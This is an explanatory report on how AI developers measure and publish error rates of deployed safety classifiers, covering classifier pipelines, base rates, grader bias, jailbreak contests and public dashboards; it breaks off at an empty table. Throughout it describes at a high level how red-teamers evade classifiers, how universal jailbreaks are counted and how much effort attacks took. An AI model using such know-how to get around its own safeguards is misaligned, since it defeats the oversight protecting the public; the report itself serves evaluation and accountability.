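# Public reporting of error rates and known gaps in deployed AI safety classifiers

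## What safety classifiers do and who is told about their errors

A safety classifier is an automated system that checks requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, and labels them as allowed or not. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI run classifiers alongside their most capable models, mainly to stop people from getting help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Classifiers sometimes block harmless work and sometimes let harmful material through. An error of either kind that the provider knows about is a known gap. Providers publish some figures on these errors in research papers, in documents released with new models and on web pages that they promise to keep up to date. What outsiders can learn from these figures depends on what the provider counted and at which stage of handling a request.

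### The path of a request

According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including web search results, stored memory and files. If someone asks Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to explain the code in a folder, a line in one of the files can therefore trigger a block even if the typed question was innocent.

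If the input passes, the model starts to answer, and checking continues as it writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which Anthropic built to guard against weapons-related requests. Its first stage is a linear probe, a calculation that takes very little compute and uses the numbers the main model produces internally as it generates text. When the probe's score passes a set level, the system sends the exchange to a second stage, a smaller language model trained for this job, which reads the answer together with the question. The system then combines the two scores and cuts the answer off if the result is too high. In December 2025 the team tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic,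 and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, which in live use would mean about 500 refusals per million exchanges.

When a classifier flags a request, the refusal may arrive before the model has written anything or partway through an answer, according to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guidance for developers. For many flagged requests, a less capable fallback model answers instead. Opus 5.5 hands flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, but flagged attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning get no answer from any model. In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, so one false alarm can affect more than one answer.

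A request that passes every live check may still be examined later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions analysing patterns of misuse after the fact, and the company's Transparency Hub, a public page about its safety practices, lists account restrictions and investigations across several accounts. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement, with safety classifiers between the refusals it trains into its models and the detection it does offline.

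### Two kinds of error

Whatever the design, every message ends up in one of four cells.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful message** | Correct block (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
| **Harmless message** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct pass (true negative) |

Two ratios follow from the table. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags. A classifier that flagged every message would have perfect recall but would make the product unusable. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful.

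Most classifiers produce a score rather than a yes or no, and the provider picks the threshold above which content is flagged. The ten messages below and their scores are invented for illustration.

| Score | Request | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Write ransomware | Harmful |
| 0.91 | Break into a stranger's mail server | Harmful |
| 0.84 | Analyse a captured virus in order to remove it | Harmless |
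| 0.72 | Copy stolen files out of a company's network | Harmful |
| 0.61 | Look for weak points in the user's own program | Harmless |
| 0.48 | Explain a famous software flaw for an exam | Harmless |
| 0.39 | Fix a bug in a program that is in fact spyware | Harmful |
| 0.22 | Configure a firewall | Harmless |
| 0.10 | Summarise news about a cyberattack | Harmless |
| 0.03 | Translate a recipe | Harmless |

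Three thresholds give three quite different classifiers:

| Threshold | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 100% | 57% |

At 0.9 no legitimate user notices the classifier, and half of the harmful requests succeed. At 0.3 the classifier catches the spyware request, but it also blocks the virus analyst, the programmer and the student. No threshold sorts all ten correctly, because the spyware request scores lower than three harmless ones; that would take a better classifier, one that ranks the messages differently. (Real traffic also contains a far smaller share of harmful messages than four in ten, which makes high precision much harder to reach.)

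The example depends on knowing which messages are harmful. For a real classifier, the provider's policy determines that. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines false positives as cases "where classifiers fire on out-of-scope content". The scope includes dual-use biology, meaning work that could be used for either medicine or a weapon. Blocking a vaccine researcher's virology question therefore counts as a correct detection, though the researcher would surely call it a mistake.

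### The safety margin and jailbreaks

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it calls this band of requests the safety margin. It set a larger margin for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch. In a later post on the model's cyber safeguards, Anthropic gave ransomware as an example of what the classifiers should always block, and debugging and firewall configuration as examples of what they should allow. Between these is "low-risk dual use", such as finding software flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic intentionally blocks a large fraction of these requests.

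A provider can move the boundary by changing the threshold or by retraining the classifier. Anthropic reported two such changes with a figure for the error that fell but none for the one that might have risen. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026, after rewriting the rules from which it generates training data and retraining the classifier, it reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. It said the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no miss rate for either version. In June, a new cyber classifier had blocked one reported way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless coding work more often, but Anthropic did not say how much more often.

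The reported workaround was a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Unlike an ordinary miss, which is accidental, a jailbreak lets an attacker cause misses on demand, so its seriousness depends on how much it unlocks. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin and give an attacker little of use, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour. Developers most fear universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of prohibited requests.

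The number of universal jailbreaks reported depends on how "universal" is defined. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently gets past safeguards on a majority of the target questions in a field. They had red-teamers, people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, spend about 1,700 hours testing the finished version with eight questions about weapons. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but one attack reached that level on more than five. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote on its Transparency Hub that no universal jailbreak had yet been discovered against its newest generation of classifiers. A reader using the majority definition could reasonably ask whether the attack that worked on most of the questions counts.

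### The classifier and the model's own refusals

Developers also train the main model to decline dangerous requests. This training is separate from the classifiers, but the two are easy to confuse from outside. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, tell developers that a classifier block and a refusal by the model are both labeled "refusal", though an additional field names the classifier responsible for a block.

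Published figures often combine the model's own refusals with the classifiers' blocks as well. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The model alone blocked 14% of them, and the model with classifiers blocked 95.6%. Because Anthropic gave both numbers, readers can calculate that the classifiers stopped about 95% of what the model would have let through. This is close to the combined figure only because the model blocked so few attempts by itself. If the model had blocked 90% by itself, a combined figure of 95% would have meant that the classifiers caught just half of the remainder.

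False alarms raise the same difficulty. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research paper behind that announcement, reports that adding classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations from free and paying users. That is roughly 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues present their own 0.05% as a large improvement on this figure, although theirs is the share of traffic that the classifiers flagged and the older one is a difference between two refusal rates. In a closer comparison, they rebuilt the older design with thresholds chosen to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. Most of the drop from 0.38% therefore occurred before they introduced the new architecture.

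OpenAI's figures do not show how often its classifiers miss something or block the wrong person. A system card is a document published with a model that reports its safety tests and safeguards. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says that its jailbreak tests target the main model without the safeguards used in production, and it describes the result as a measure of "one layer of robustness". This is a sensible way to test a model. OpenAI also warns that error rates on its hardest test conversations do not represent average traffic.

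### Who could use the information

False alarms directly affect users. If users know that a classifier blocked their request, and on what subject, they can rephrase it, move to another model or apply for one of the programmes that give verified professionals looser restrictions. Anthropic asks them to report wrongful blocks and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. It also tells users of Fable 5 and its successor 5.1 that it is working to reduce false positives. A false-positive rate for their own field would let users judge whether the product suits their work, which matters to people such as nurses and network administrators.

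Anthropic advises developers who build products on its models to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model for the volume of refusals they expect, because otherwise fallbacks become plain refusals under load. Its guidance gives no false positive rate for estimating that volume. The closest information is in its billing rules. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests refused before any output in biology, the development of competing AI models and the extraction of reasoning, because it measures few false positives in those categories. It does not charge for such refusals in cybersecurity, so a developer may infer that false positives are more common there, but not how common.

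Researchers could do more with the same facts than anyone else outside the company. They could use the test data, the threshold and the results by subject to check a provider's claim, compare two providers, or find a group of people whom a classifier blocks unusually often. Some already look for misses through Anthropic's bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses.

Governments have to decide whether a weakness calls for action. On 12 June 2026, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users until the start of July. Anthropic's tests later indicated that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Officials can match their response to a gap if they know how serious it is and what other models can already do. Anthropic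 has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to hand over its new safeguards for independent testing, which is much more than it offers anyone else.

The public includes people who have never used the model but would still suffer from a successful attack. Unlike users, they see no block messages that they could complain about. Published error rates would let them, or journalists and legislators acting for them, hold a company to its promises.

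To judge a classifier, an outsider needs to know how much it misses, on which subjects and at what threshold, but someone trying to evade it would want much the same information. Anthropic has published a detailed account of which cyber tasks Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block, but it also charges for some refused requests, which it says is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. When it invited the public to attack a test system in February 2025, it graded the attempts automatically, and it later said this quick feedback had made the system easier to break than it would be in real use. Disclosing errors therefore carries some risk, but how much depends on the particular fact disclosed.

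### How public reporting began

Social-media companies were publishing regular reports on content moderation well before AI developers did, with counts of removed posts, closed accounts and successful appeals. The first AI hub, Anthropic's Transparency Hub, was similar. It opened on 27 February 2025 with figures on banned accounts, appeals, overturned bans, government requests for data, and reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material (Anthropic, 2025). Overturned bans are the closest of these figures to a count of false positives, but they count whole accounts, and only those whose owners appealed.

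OpenAI followed on 14 May 2025 with its Safety Evaluations Hub. Critics were claiming at the time that the company did not take safety seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. The hub was a dashboard, a page of safety figures that the provider says it will keep up to date, whereas a system card describes a model at launch. OpenAI said it would share "a subset" of its results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, and this subset covered harmful content, jailbreaks and factual errors, among other things. Investing.com's *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025) described the jailbreak tests as attempts to get around the model's safety training. OpenAI still tests that layer separately from its classifiers.

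Anthropic published error figures specifically for its classifiers, 4.4% and 0.38%, in a research announcement on 3 February 2025, three weeks before its hub opened. It was still preparing the system for deployment at the time.

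## How a published error rate is produced

The two error figures in Anthropic's February 2025 announcement, 4.4% for jailbreaks and 0.38 points for refusals, came from separate tests, one on machine-written attacks and the other on ordinary conversations. The announcement also reported that people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, but they were attacking an earlier prototype. The research paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, reports that this prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Both documents mention the high refusal rate, but a reader who remembers only the headline numbers will picture a single system that withstood thousands of hours of attack and hardly ever blocked anyone.

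Any published error rate depends on the provider's decisions about which system to test, what material to test it on, who judges the right answer, where to set the threshold, what counts as one case and how to combine the results. Most of these decisions can change the error rate even if the classifier stays the same.

### Test sets and live traffic

A provider can test a classifier on examples whose correct labels it has, or on the messages users send. A labeled test set contains enough harmful material to measure recall, but often so much that precision looks far better than it would in use. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) compares three classifiers on 5,761 harmful prompts and only 600 harmless ones. All three had a precision above 98%, though each missed roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts. One of them, Meta's Llama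 Guard 3, caught 73.6% of the harmful prompts and flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. If one message in a hundred were harmful, these rates would give a precision of about 13%.

The choice of harmless material matters too. Sharma and colleagues tried their improved classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons, on several kinds.

| Harmless material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| General Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more refusals than without classifiers |
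| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions | 1.50% |
| Real users' chemistry questions to a chatbot | 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% that the model refused by itself |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, which experts wrote to be very hard | 26.05% |

Anthropic's announcement gave only the first of these, which is the right figure for an average user but nearly useless to a chemist. The researchers found that, at the same level of robustness, larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on the exam questions, so they expected these rates to fall as models improved.

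Live traffic is more representative, but it is unlabeled. The 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported includes every flag, right or wrong. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of their paper, calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The two rates are close only if nearly all the flagged queries were harmless. This is quite likely for weapons-related classifiers, because harmful queries are probably much rarer than flags.

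### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, meaning the harmful share before any filtering, is then 1 in 100,000. A classifier with 95% recall catches 95 of the harmful exchanges and misses 5. If it also flags 0.05% of the harmless exchanges, it produces about 5,000 false positives. Of its roughly 5,095 flags, 95 are correct, so its precision is just under 2%.

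*PhreshPhish* (2025), which presents a test set for detecting fraudulent websites, gives the general formula:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With recall and the false-positive rate held constant, precision depends heavily on how common harm is:

| Harmful share of 10 million exchanges | Caught | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
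| 1 in 10 | 950,000 | 4,500 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 4,950 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | about 5,000 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | about 5,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |

Better classifiers help, but the rarer the harm, the more accurate a classifier must be for its flags to be reliable. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, calculates how many times more likely a classifier must be to flag a harmful case than a harmless one for half of its flags to be correct. The required ratio is 99 at a base rate of 1%. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000 it is 99,999, while the classifier in the example has a ratio of 1,900.

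A precision of 2% can still be acceptable, depending on what happens after a flag. If the user only gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, annoying 5,000 users in 10 million exchanges may be worth it to stop 95 dangerous requests. With the same false-positive rate of 0.05%, a provider that closed an account after every flag would punish more than 50 innocent people for each guilty one.

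Since providers rarely know the base rate exactly, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates and stating which base rate each figure assumes. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, reports precision at base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It calculates precision from the lower confidence bound for recall and the upper confidence bound for the false positive rate. If it used the measured rates instead, precision would be 100% whenever the service flagged no harmless texts, even in a very small test.

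### Misses that nobody sees

The provider in the example can check its 5,095 flags and find the 95 correct ones. The five misses are among the 9,994,905 exchanges that passed, and nothing in the logs distinguishes them from the rest.

Random sampling could find the misses, but reviewers would have to read about two million exchanges for each one. A review of 10,000 exchanges would almost certainly find none. By a standard rule of thumb, if a random sample contains no cases, the true rate is below three divided by the sample size, with 95% confidence. Finding none in 10,000 therefore allows a miss rate of up to 0.03% of passed traffic, or about 3,000 misses. With 95 catches and 3,000 misses, recall would be 3%, so the review could not distinguish an excellent classifier from a terrible one.

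Reviewers make mistakes too. An automated reviewer that wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless exchanges would raise about 2,000 false alarms for each real miss.

A provider is more likely to find misses if it samples exchanges where they are more common. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, it could sensibly sample the exchanges that the first stage escalates and the second clears. But that sample would exclude attacks that score low on the first stage, which are the misses the provider most needs to find.

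Developers measure recall on attacks they already have. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not gone into training the classifiers, which avoids testing a classifier on examples it has already learned. This is still recall on those red-teamers' attacks, and the attacks in live traffic may differ.

### Labels and automated graders

When there are hundreds of thousands of attempts, developers usually have another language model decide whether each attack succeeded. Sharma and colleagues first had models without safeguards answer each forbidden question. A model then made a checklist of the key information in those answers, and a grading model counted how many items appeared in the answer the attacker obtained.

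The definition of a successful attack differed between two tests in the same paper. In the contest for human attackers, an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as an average unguarded answer. In the automated test that produced the 4.4%, an answer had to cover at least 25% of the topics in the unguarded answers, including two distinct harmful ones, and pass further checks by other models.

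Graders can err in both directions. Sharma and colleagues found that the best-scoring contestants had mostly exploited the checklist, for instance by getting very long answers that collected points through volume. Many of these answers were much less useful than their scores implied, so the grader made the system look weaker than it was. In a later update to its announcement of the February 2025 public demonstration, Anthropic reported that the grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, and that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes.

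Small grading errors matter most when successes are rare. Take an invented grader that recognises 90% of harmful answers and wrongly marks 2% of harmless ones as harmful. If 1% of attacks really succeed, the measured rate will be

0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.9%,

nearly three times the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct such a bias. In this case, one subtracts the 2% from the measured rate and divides by 0.88, the difference between the grader's two rates. With the same grader, a published figure of 4.4% would mean a true rate of about 2.7%.

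The correction works only if someone has measured the grader's errors against reliable labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers report those error rates, whether they corrected the result, and what their confidence intervals cover. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing evaluations treat the grader's output as the truth or apply only rough corrections.

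Timing causes a further error, because a classifier that cuts off an answer may do so after the user has already read something dangerous. Sharma and colleagues found this in 117 of 10,000 attack attempts (1.17%), which is not negligible against a headline attack success rate of 4.4%. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, and warn that this may understate attacks' success rate.

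### The threshold behind the figure

A recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak collection while staying within set limits on false positives. This is a reasonable way to tune a product, but if the published result includes attacks used for tuning, it will somewhat overstate the classifier's performance.

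When Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers, they similarly chose the weights to minimise successful attacks on the test set itself. This probably made little difference for their best pair, because equal weights worked almost as well.

A published figure for overall accuracy can also hide a poor result at the threshold a provider would use. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested safety classifiers with and without written-out reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless messages, one classifier caught 13.8% of harmful messages with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without it.

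### Exchanges, conversations and averages

False-positive rates sound smaller when the unit is smaller. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags 0.25% of exchanges and that a working session has 20 of them. If the flags are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a session is

1 − (1 − 0.0025)²⁰ = 4.9%.

A provider could truthfully publish either number. The session figure is closer to what users experience in Anthropic's apps, where one flag can affect the rest of a conversation.

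But flags are rarely independent. A virologist may trigger several in an afternoon, while most people never trigger any. If every exchange in each affected session were falsely flagged, only 0.25% of sessions would contain a false flag. The same rate per exchange could therefore mean that anywhere from 0.25% to 5% of sessions contain one, and finding the actual share requires a count by session or by user.

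Anthropic's two papers are also harder to compare because Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations, whereas Cunningham and colleagues counted queries. At 0.05% per query, a conversation with eight queries would have about a 0.4% chance of a flag, again assuming independence. If the older figure counted a refusal anywhere in a conversation, the change of unit alone could explain much of the apparent improvement.

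An error rate averaged over subjects or questions also depends on which ones are included and how they are weighted. In the 2025 contest, attackers got a sufficiently detailed answer to the hardest of the ten questions in four reports and to the easiest in more than 30, so a different set of questions would have produced a different success rate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes weighting each category's failure rate by how common the category is in real use, since a 1% failure rate matters more where requests are frequent. This suits everyday harms, but for weapons it would give almost no weight to the rare request that could cause the most damage, so a provider would do better to publish each category's rate separately.

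### Measuring the old system again

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared their final system with the rebuilt 2025 design and two intermediate ones. One intermediate design classifies each answer together with its question. The other adds a first stage that uses less compute, and the final system replaces that stage with a probe. For each system, the team counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

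| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's summary describes the final refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, using a starting rate of 0.38%. The drop is 32% when calculated from the 0.073% in the paper's own table. The final system refused slightly more traffic than either intermediate design. Its clearest advantage was that it needed only 3.5% of the extra computing power that the rebuilt 2025 design used.

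The older figure is also a poor starting point for a reason that favours Anthropic. It came from a classifier for chemical weapons alone, while the 2026 systems also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to that wider range, false positives rose to about 1.74% of traffic. The refusal rate therefore fell by 32%, 87% or 97%, depending on the starting point. The re-measured figure is the best one for judging the new design, because the team set the older systems' thresholds by a common standard and counted refusals in the same way.

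The figures for successful attacks are less conclusive than they look in the table. If the final system had been exactly as vulnerable as the rebuilt one, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. The chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%, even on the generous assumption that attempts are independent. The contests also differed for the last two systems, when the team raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and showed participants sample questions with their checklists. The classifiers did not all guard the same model either.

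Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many comparisons of attack success rates are invalid for reasons of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted for unequal effort by dividing by the number of attempts, but this cannot correct for a change in the questions or the rewards. They also excluded participants whose queries the classifiers seldom blocked, because these people might have been using the free access for something else.

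### When nobody finds a universal jailbreak

None of the roughly 198,000 attempts on the final system got it to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Attackers learn from their failures, copy each other and concentrate on whatever looks promising, so a thousand attempts may be variations on one idea. Once somebody finds an attack that works, they can repeat it, and the success rate jumps. The rule of thumb from random sampling, which would put the success rate below 0.0015%, is unreliable here because it assumes that each attempt is a separate draw from the same population.

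Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 shows how quickly this can happen. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, so a statistical limit calculated on the fifth day would have looked very reassuring. Four participants passed them all on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. By the end, the 339 people who had passed at least one level had held more than 300,000 chats.

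A different group of attackers can also overturn the result. The paid contest against the two-stage system produced no universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the contest did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The result also depends on what the testers count as part of the system. One entry in the 2025 contest at first appeared to be a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had already flagged the answer, so they did not count it against the classifier. That is fair in a paper about classifiers, but a failure in another component can also give a criminal the answer.

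These contests give better evidence about the effort an attack requires. Against the rebuilt 2025 design, four attacks drew sufficiently detailed answers to every question, and their inventors reported an average of 27 hours' work. The only such attack on the next design took 100 hours. These figures are rough because they come from the attackers' own reports, and the second rests on a single case, but they still give some indication of effort, which a result of "none found" does not. Participants in the 2025 contest also had little reason to seek more detailed answers, because an answer earned payment once it had half the detail of one from an unguarded model.

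### Relative figures and missing baselines

A relative figure leaves out the starting rate. A fall from 10% to 1.5% and a fall from 0.1% to 0.015% are both 85% reductions, but the first would greatly change a product and most users would never notice the second. Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks for Fable 5, but that figure counts fallbacks in its own testing and is not an error rate.

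The rules can also change between the two measurements. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the model's newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to help find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop ways of exploiting them. Blocking a request to find a vulnerability was correct under the old rules but would be a false positive under the new ones, so the 60% reflects both a more accurate classifier and a more permissive policy.

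Results with safeguards need a baseline for the same reason. Sharma and colleagues ran a random sample of the prompts from their contest against several versions of the model.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training, no classifiers | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and a classifier on requests | 2% |
| Safety training and classifiers on requests and answers | 0.5% |

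About 84% of the attackers' prompts failed even against the model with no safeguards, probably because the attackers had reworded the questions so much that they no longer asked for anything harmful. If Anthropic had published only the last row, readers might have wrongly concluded that its safeguards stopped 99.5% of attacks. The automated test had a much higher success rate without safeguards, 86%, partly because the researchers had removed prompts that did not work on an unguarded model.

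Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, make this into a general demand. They work at FAR.AI, a research organisation, and use "mitigation" for any safeguard, including refusal training and classifiers. A test before mitigation estimates what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed. A test after mitigation shows how well the safeguards hold, but only against the attacks tried, so it sets a lower limit on the possible harm. The two results together lead to different decisions:

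| | Guarded model refuses reliably | Guarded model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous abilities found** | Probably safe to release, even with the model's files open to all | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before a more capable successor |
| **Dangerous abilities found** | May be safe as an online service with restrictions; the company must protect the model's files from theft | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

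A reader who sees only the result after mitigation cannot tell the two rows apart. A model that refuses every dangerous request might be incapable of helping, or it might help a great deal after a single jailbreak.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated the point with four models then in use. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), their shorter account, reports that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the team rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with fewer than 15%. Based on the knowledge test alone, the two would have appeared equally risky. The evidence is limited because the team had no access to versions without safeguards and relied on questions mild enough to get past the safeguards. They also describe their cut-offs for "dangerous" as arbitrary.

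The proposal has practical problems. Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, so a version without mitigation may not exist until someone builds it for the test. Bowen and colleagues accept this and say that companies should then build one. Detailed results on dangerous abilities could also be too sensitive to publish. In that case, Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies give the full methods and results to government bodies and tell the public at least whether the model crossed a danger threshold fixed in advance.

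## What public dashboards and classifier model cards contain

Readers can recalculate the main figures in the research papers on Anthropic's classifiers from the details provided. But someone who wants to know how well a safety classifier works is more likely to look at a company's dashboard or the document that comes with a product. These differ widely in what they measure, and some contain no error rates.

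OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, opened in May 2025, shows test scores for its models. Its newer Deployment Safety Hub, whose front page is *Deployment safety*, collects system cards and similar documents. Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports the numbers of banned accounts and appeals, among other things. Classifiers that other companies can use have their own documents. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the free text and image classifier behind its Moderation API. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) also published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images.

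| Document | What it measures | On what data | Misses | Dates and versions | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Evaluations Hub | The model's unsafe answers, needless refusals, factual errors and handling of conflicting instructions | Prepared test prompts | The main model's only | Results by model, one date for the page | "Periodically", according to OpenAI |
| Deployment Safety Hub | Depends on the card | Depends on the card | In some cards | Dated cards, with later changes in addenda | When OpenAI releases or changes a product |
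| Transparency Hub, enforcement figures | Bans, appeals, overturned bans, reports of CSAM | Real accounts | None | Dated, but no classifier versions | About every six months |
| Moderation API sheet | How well the classifier ranks harmful texts above harmless ones | Public collections of text | Only within a combined score | Names the version; tests from September 2024 | Issued in June 2026 with the 2024 results |
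| CSAM classifier card | Performance on photographs and AI-generated images, and by age, race and sex | A test set, live uploads and partners' platforms | Names groups on which the classifier does worse | Dated 16 November 2026 | First edition |

### OpenAI's two hubs

For harmful content, the Safety Evaluations Hub reports how often the model avoided unsafe output and how often it answered harmless requests. An automated grader marks the answers. Subtracting each score from 100% gives something like a miss rate and a false-positive rate, but these rates describe the main model's answers to prepared prompts rather than a classifier's performance.

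For the hub's main jailbreak score, OpenAI runs StrongReject, an academic test made up of known jailbreak techniques, and counts only the 10% of techniques that work best on each prompt. A model that withstands 18 of 20 techniques on every prompt would average 90% but score zero on this measure, because the two techniques that count both succeed. Such strict scoring seems right, since a real attacker would also use whatever works best. The hub's remaining parts, on factual errors and on conflicting instructions, have little to do with safety classifiers.

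OpenAI said that the hub's results were a snapshot and covered only text, and it told readers to consult its system cards as well.

The hub was supposed to follow models after their launch, and OpenAI did change it at least once. It began with two sets of harmful-content tests, one standard and one harder. *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, a private tutorial about the page, lists a third set, Production Benchmarks, which uses longer conversations. OpenAI still listed the hub in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025), but in 2026 its general safety page directed readers to the Deployment Safety Hub, according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' web pages. The tutorial is undated, so it is uncertain whether OpenAI still updates the older hub. For models released in 2026, the newer hub is the safer place to look.

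The *GPT-5 System Card* describes OpenAI's standard harmful-content test as saturated, meaning that the company's models all score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them. This gave OpenAI a good reason to add tests. Any dashboard that runs for years will face the same problem. Scores on the old test stop being informative, but if the provider switches to a new one, readers can no longer compare new models with old ones. A provider can keep them comparable by running both tests for a while or by putting older models through the new test, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they rebuilt Anthropic's 2025 classifiers.

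OpenAI's Deployment Safety Hub is closer to a document archive than to a dashboard. In late November 2026 its front page listed eight recent entries, including a card for GPT-6 Cyber and a 29 October addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card, but no scores. OpenAI dates each card and adds later changes separately, so readers can see what it claimed about a model and when. But to follow one error rate over time, they have to open each card and check that the test stayed the same.

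Some system cards cover classifiers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) defines recall for the classifiers that check a user's prompt, for those that check the finished image, and for the two layers together. The combined figure is valuable because readers cannot calculate it from the other two. If each layer catches 80% of harmful requests, combined recall is 96% when their misses are unrelated, since only 4% of those requests get past both, but it is 80% when both layers miss exactly the same requests.

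### Why enforcement counts are not error rates

Anthropic's Transparency Hub has the longest run of figures, but they count the company's actions on accounts. Anthropic published its first counts, for the second half of 2024, in February 2025 and added those for the first half of 2025 in August. The campaign site No AI Lockout has copied a third set from a version of the hub dated 29 January 2026. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

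| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
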